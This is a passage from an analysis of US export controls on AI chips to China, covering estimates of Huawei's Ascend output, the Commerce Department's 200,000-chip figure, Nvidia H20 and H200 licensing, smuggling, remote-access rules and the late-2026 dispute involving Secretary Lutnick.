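Many of those 80 do not work. Estimates of SMIC's yield in early 2025 differed. CSIS put it at around 20 percent, according to TrendForce, while the Financial Times reported nearly 40 percent for Huawei's latest AI chips. Mizuho Securities estimated about 30 percent for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Packaging causes further losses, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of chips survive it.

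The table's figures are the 80 dies multiplied by the lowest and highest of these yields, then reduced by a fifth for packaging. This treats each yield as the share of dies that work.

| | 20 percent yield | 40 percent yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer | 16 | 32 |
| Finished 910Bs per wafer (one die each) | 13 | 26 |
| Finished 910Cs per wafer (two dies each) | 6 | 13 |
| Wafers needed for 200,000 910Bs | 15,600 | 7,800 |
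| Wafers needed for 200,000 910Cs | 31,300 | 15,600 |

Lutnick's figure of 200,000 most naturally refers to finished chips, since Coons had asked about chips and Kessler later spoke of chips. 200,000 wafers of AI chips would have yielded between 1.3 million and 5.1 million finished Ascends, while 200,000 good dies would have been enough for 160,000 910Bs or 80,000 910Cs.

The conversion also shows that SMIC had enough wafer capacity to exceed Kessler's ceiling. CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm capacity at 20,000 wafers a month. At the lower yield, 200,000 910Cs would take about seven weeks of that output, and at the higher yield less than a month. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an April 2025 report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC would have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month that year. A limit of 200,000 would therefore need another cause, such as a shortage of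 memory or a decision by SMIC to use most of its wafers for other products. SMIC had a commercial reason to favour phone processors, because they are smaller and a larger share of them come out usable.

### Counts of Huawei's 2025 output

Much higher numbers were already public when Lutnick testified. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei was set to deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025 to customers such as state telecom companies and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. TrendForce pointed out the contrast with Lutnick's number the day after the hearing. In May, Mizuho had forecast 700,000.

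In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated Huawei's output for the year at 805,000 Ascend chips, 653,000 of them 910Cs. They called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark" and expected Huawei to run short of memory before it ran short of dies.

In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was more cautious. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 400,000 chips as the middle case for 2025 and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. He also attributed an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025 to SemiAnalysis, which conflicts with the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues had published in September. Their article gives a similar figure, 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, but as the number that Chinese-made memory could support in 2026.

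IDC's count became public on 1 April 2026, when Reuters reported on data it had reviewed. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026) puts Huawei's 2025 shipments in China at around 812,000 AI chips, almost exactly the figure in McGuire's aggressive case. Chinese vendors together shipped 1.65 million AI accelerator cards, or 41 percent of a market of about 4 million. T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit, was second among Chinese vendors with 265,000. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million.

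Lutnick's original statement, which was about all of China, is even further from IDC's data than Kessler's statement about Huawei. The 1.65 million cards IDC counted are about eight times 200,000. But this comparison is less fair to Lutnick because IDC counted by brand, so its total may include cards too weak to qualify as advanced and cards with chips made by foreign foundries.

Epoch AI also estimated in 2026 that Huawei had produced about 800,000 Ascends in 2025. Epoch AI's earlier *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* had cited a reported target of 400,000. The 2026 estimate only partly corroborates the one by Patel and colleagues, because both start from a Chinese stockpile of 13 million memory stacks. IDC's shipment data are a different kind of evidence and give nearly the same number. Even if all three figures were too high and McGuire's middle case were right,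 Huawei would have made twice as many chips as Kessler's upper limit.

### Why the numbers differ

A mix-up over units cannot explain the fourfold gap between Lutnick's figure and IDC's. The Reuters report uses "cards" and "chips" interchangeably, but a card is a circuit board that carries at least one packaged chip. If some cards held two, Huawei would have shipped more than 812,000 chips. Even if all 812,000 units were dies and every one went into a 910C, which uses two, Huawei would have shipped 406,000 chips, about twice Lutnick's figure.

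The difference between production and shipments explains little of the gap either. Huawei could have delivered chips in 2025 that it had finished in 2024, so shipments might exceed a year's production. But to reconcile the two numbers, it would have needed more than 600,000 finished chips in storage at the start of 2025. Patel and colleagues put its entire 2024 output at 507,000 and describe those chips as shipped. The Financial Times gave an even lower figure for 2024.

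Dies from TSMC are a much better explanation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would make a million 910Cs. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that CSIS's industry sources said about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave 750,000.

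Patel and colleagues put TSMC's contribution higher, at more than 2.9 million dies. By their count, 2025's Ascends contained about 1.46 million dies, with two in each of the 653,000 910Cs and one in each of the others. If a fifth of chips failed in packaging, Huawei used about 1.8 million dies that year. The 2024 chips, most of them 910Bs, would have needed no more than about 950,000. Huawei could therefore have built every Ascend of both years from TSMC's dies alone, though it probably used some from SMIC, which Patel and colleagues believe was producing Ascend dies in large numbers by 2025.

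Physical evidence supports the same conclusion. In October 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights said it had taken apart multiple samples of the 910C and concluded that TSMC had made their dies. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the firm also found an older type of high-bandwidth memory and identified parts from Samsung and SK Hynix. A handful of samples cannot establish what share of Huawei's chips had foreign parts. McGuire nevertheless thought SMIC might have made few or no 910Bs and 910Cs, partly because the next chips in Huawei's plans for 2026 had less processing power than the 910C.

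Huawei could have made little use of foreign dies without foreign memory. BIS announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, out of the 13 million that China obtained overall. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks and lost a fifth of its chips in packaging, which still leaves enough for about a million. Chinese manufacturers could not have supplied the memory instead. Even at the start of 2026, CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, made too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of Ascends.

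Huawei's foreign parts explain how it could ship so many chips, but not why Kessler's number was so low. The department may have counted only chips with dies made in China. Moolenaar's phrase "indigenously manufacture" suggests this, and 200,000 may be a fair estimate on that basis. Outside experts disagree too much about SMIC's output to settle whether it is. McGuire allowed that SMIC might have made almost none of Huawei's dies, while Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs.

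Kessler gave a ceiling for Ascend chips in general and said that most or all of them would go to companies in China, which receive finished chips wherever the dies were made. His words do not support reading the figure as covering only chips made without TSMC. The department must also have known about the TSMC dies, since it was already investigating TSMC over them by April 2025. The figure of 200,000 was a serious underestimate of how many Ascends Huawei could supply, which is what lawmakers had asked about. It may have been closer as an estimate of how many Huawei could make without TSMC.

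## Whether the controls slow Chinese AI: the decisions to sell Nvidia's H20 and H200

Export controls have left China with much less AI computing power than the United States. How much they slow Chinese AI models is less certain, because Chinese companies also get American chips through smugglers, foreign subsidiaries and rented data centres. Lawmakers and industry used estimates of Huawei's output to argue over which Nvidia chips the United States should sell to China.

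### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed the decision in July. Lutnick defended the reversal by describing the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He argued that Chinese programmers would go on writing software for American hardware while American companies kept the stronger chips. According to *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026), an article on the site ChinaTechNews, he said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

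John Moolenaar thought Lutnick was making the wrong comparison. In his July 2025 letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP, he argued that the H20 should be judged against the chips Chinese companies could buy at home in large numbers, and that it far surpassed them at running finished models. He wrote that H20s had directly enabled R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Tencent had reportedly also used them for training, probably in a cluster of more than 4,550 chips, the size at which US rules would treat it as a supercomputer.

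In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review for applicants who met additional security requirements.

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 such chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, which had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the numbers in November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Defense Department has identified both companies as having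 ties to the Chinese military.

When Lutnick testified on 22 April 2026, Senator Chris Coons asked him whether any H200s had gone to China. Lutnick said none had. He said his department had licensed them, but the Chinese government had not allowed the sale. Coons challenged this in a letter on 5 May, which his office published in *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026). He pointed out that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told reporters on 17 March that both governments had given the necessary approvals and that Nvidia was restarting production for China.

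Lutnick was probably right that nothing had shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the House records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". His account of Beijing's position is harder to reconcile with Huang's, unless China had approved some purchases in principle and then held up the deliveries. Nvidia made what it calls "limited shipments" of H200s at some point, but said in November that it had stopped.

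### Huawei's output as an argument for both sides

Moolenaar cited Kessler's estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips to argue against selling the H20. He reasoned that with so few Huawei chips available, Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia would have no other supplier, so a ban would reduce Nvidia's revenue without sending its customers to Huawei.

Huang saw a stronger Huawei as a reason to sell to China. If Chinese companies can switch to Ascend, he argued, each refused sale gives Huawei money and customers, and more programmers learn to use its software. Caputo and Curi (2026) write in *Scoop*, an Axios report, that Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips would discourage China from developing its own. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, put the argument more bluntly in November 2026, saying that neither the China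 hawks nor the Communist Party "wants American chips in China".

The case for selling the H20 was stronger if Huawei was strong, so Kessler's low estimate was awkward for his own department, which defended the sales a month after he gave it.

IDC's later data support Huang's claim that Chinese buyers had an alternative. But many of Huawei's 2025 chips depended on foreign dies and memory that the controls now keep it from replacing. So although its sales that year are good evidence that Chinese customers will buy Ascends, they are much weaker evidence that Huawei can keep making as many.

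David Feith, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and is now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, rejects the claim that export controls cause China to develop its own substitutes. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) lists industries that China came to dominate or supply for itself without comparable American controls, including solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail. He argues that Beijing wants self-reliance whatever Washington does, and that selling it chips would only subsidise the effort.

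The examples show that China has reasons to replace foreign suppliers even without export controls. But controls can still affect how quickly it does so. Losing access to TSMC, for example, made Huawei a large customer for SMIC's advanced chips. The controls probably raised Chinese demand for domestic chips while making those chips harder to produce, and the second effect has so far been larger for the most advanced chips.

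### Aggregate compute

Supporters of strict controls prefer to measure aggregate compute, which depends on both the number of chips and how powerful each one is. Feith cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that measures 2026 production in equivalents of the B300, one of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Huawei 62,000 to 160,000, about 1 to 2 percent as much.

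Most of that gap remains whichever estimate of Huawei's chip production is right. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At that ratio, the 812,000 Huawei chips that IDC counted for 2025 equal roughly 100,000 to 160,000 top Nvidia chips, and this overstates Huawei's computing power because many were the older 910B. Kessler's 200,000 would equal 25,000 to 40,000. Huawei's output would be about half a percent of forecast US production by Kessler's count and about 2 percent by IDC's. The department's underestimate therefore seriously weakens the claim that Chinese buyers had no alternative, but only slightly weakens the claim that the United States is far ahead.

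Feith cites a projection that Nvidia's lead could grow to 17 times by 2027. Feith also says that Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in early 2026, still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

But 1 to 2 percent is only Huawei's share of production, and China has much more computing power than that suggests. The forecast leaves out the American chips that China imports and the chips from other Chinese designers, which together shipped about as many as Huawei in 2025.

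### Dependence and Moolenaar's threshold

Lutnick's middle course ties what China may buy to what American companies can make. Each time Nvidia brings out a better chip, the fourth-best one improves too, even if Huawei has made no progress. Moolenaar accepted the goal of keeping China dependent on American hardware, but in his August 2025 letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP he proposed tying sales to Chinese production instead.

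Under Moolenaar's "rolling technical threshold", American companies could sell China only chips slightly better than the best one China makes in commercial quantities. BIS would set the limit using processing performance, performance density, the speed of connections between chips and memory bandwidth, and would revise it after a yearly intelligence assessment. A second limit would cap China's total compute, counting domestic production and imports, at 10 percent of America's. Without this cap, he warned, the United States could suffer "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

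The H200 would almost certainly fail the first test, since Feith describes it as far beyond anything China can make at scale. The second test depends on volume. If an H200 does about 40 percent of the work of a B300, the chips that BIS had approved by May equal about 350,000 B300s. Together with Huawei's expected production, that comes to 6 to 7 percent of US production for 2026. All 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD requested would have come to nearly 20 percent, not counting Huawei's chips.

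Moolenaar's plan relies on the kind of estimate that proved wrong in 2025. If BIS counted too few Ascends, it would underestimate China's own compute and allow too many American chips under the cap. BIS might also wrongly conclude that Huawei's best chip was not yet in commercial production and base the threshold on a weaker one, which would block sales that Moolenaar wanted to allow.

Another weakness of Lutnick's plan is that China has to agree to it. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200 suggests that it saw the dependence Lutnick described and did not want it. Feith also suggests that some officials may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, and that some companies may already have had better chips from elsewhere. Under any of these explanations, a BIS licence was not enough to keep Chinese developers on American hardware.

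### What the shortage does to models

An AI company needs computing power to run experiments before training a model, to train it, and to serve customers afterwards, so a shortage can slow a company even if it has enough chips for one large training run. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. They have some reason to complain because they want the chips, but they also have reason to hide a weakness from investors and customers.

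DeepSeek's experience suggests that more Ascends alone would not solve the problem. Moolenaar's August letter cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek tried to train its latest model on Huawei chips, at the Communist Party's insistence, and failed because of persistent technical problems. This was one company's attempt in 2025, so it may be weak evidence about newer Ascends. But it suggests that comparisons of raw processing power overstate what Huawei's chips can do, because training also requires reliable chips, fast connections and mature software.

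Yet by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones, so a fiftyfold advantage in making chips does not produce anything like a fiftyfold advantage in models. The controls may still have slowed Chinese companies, which might have caught up if they had had more chips.

Better algorithms explain part of the difference, because they let a company train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. Another method is distillation, in which a company puts a very large number of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own on the answers. This saves some of the work of developing those abilities. Feith accuses Chinese companies of doing this to American models on a large scale. Chip controls cannot stop distillation, though a company still needs chips to train the copy and run it for customers.

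### Smuggled, foreign-owned and rented chips

China also has more compute than the controls were supposed to allow. Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of all China's AI computing power. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggled sales, but even the low end is a large addition to what Huawei can make.

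If the median estimate is right, the H200s BIS had approved by May would have added more computing power than the smugglers had, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Delivering them all would have raised China's total at the end of 2025 by more than 40 percent.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to smuggle servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

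According to Feith, Chinese companies had apparently also been buying Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore for months before BIS issued its May 2026 guidance on such sales. After Beijing threatened to retaliate, the administration shelved a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed company.

A Chinese company can also rent American chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet, so no controlled item enters China. Moolenaar would have let American cloud companies rent out chips below his threshold if they checked their customers and kept records of the work. The government first restricted rental in a November 2026 rule. The rule requires a licence above 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to *US curbs China’s remote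 access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). That is a small share of a modern training cluster, so the rule should catch most frontier training if BIS can identify the customers.

The same rule also addresses Feith's June warning that Chinese companies could order advanced chips from foundries such as TSMC. It gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, according to Morrison Foerster.

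### The dispute over Lutnick in November 2026

Washington adopted the rental rule during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that builds data centres for Chinese clients. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in about two years, and US authorities suspect that many of them ended up in China, which the company denies. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. China denies the allegation.

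The day before, Caputo and Curi had reported that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and Kessler had resisted it. Their six unnamed sources said Lutnick was the only opponent at the last meeting. By their account, he warned Trump that the curbs would "start a trade war with China", and after the group left the Oval Office he offered to "develop some options and come back". A Commerce spokesperson denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

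Bessent then confirmed part of the story on the record. He said on 13 November that his department, along with State, Defense and the US Trade Representative, had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, and that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

Bessent's account supports the claim that there was a delay but doesn't establish the motive. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* reports that critics are asking about Lutnick's friendship with Huang, and that Lutnick's former firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock when Trump nominated him. Neither fact shows that he acted for Nvidia's benefit. His stated fear of a trade war is also a plausible reason for the delay, since the administration had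 already dropped one rule under Chinese pressure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule in mid-November but, unusually, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *Bessent vs Lutnick* credits the Treasury and the White House, which is nearly the same because the council is part of the White House. Morrison Foerster treat the rule as a BIS rule, which it legally is. Lutnick's department still has to apply the rule, and Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that it gives him wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

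The quarrel was mostly about Megaspeed and the most advanced chips, and it did not end the policy of selling older ones. Bessent had said on 13 November that Trump wanted China to have nothing above the H100, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's approval of the H200. A week later, with the new rule in force, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. But Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on 29 November that the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Bloomberg's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

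Some Democrats have called on Lutnick to step down, but he remained in office in early December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips* that Lutnick backed out of a Senate hearing planned for 10 December. Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chairman, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling". Lutnick then offered only a closed interview under oath, but after further criticism he agreed to the public hearing on 17 December.
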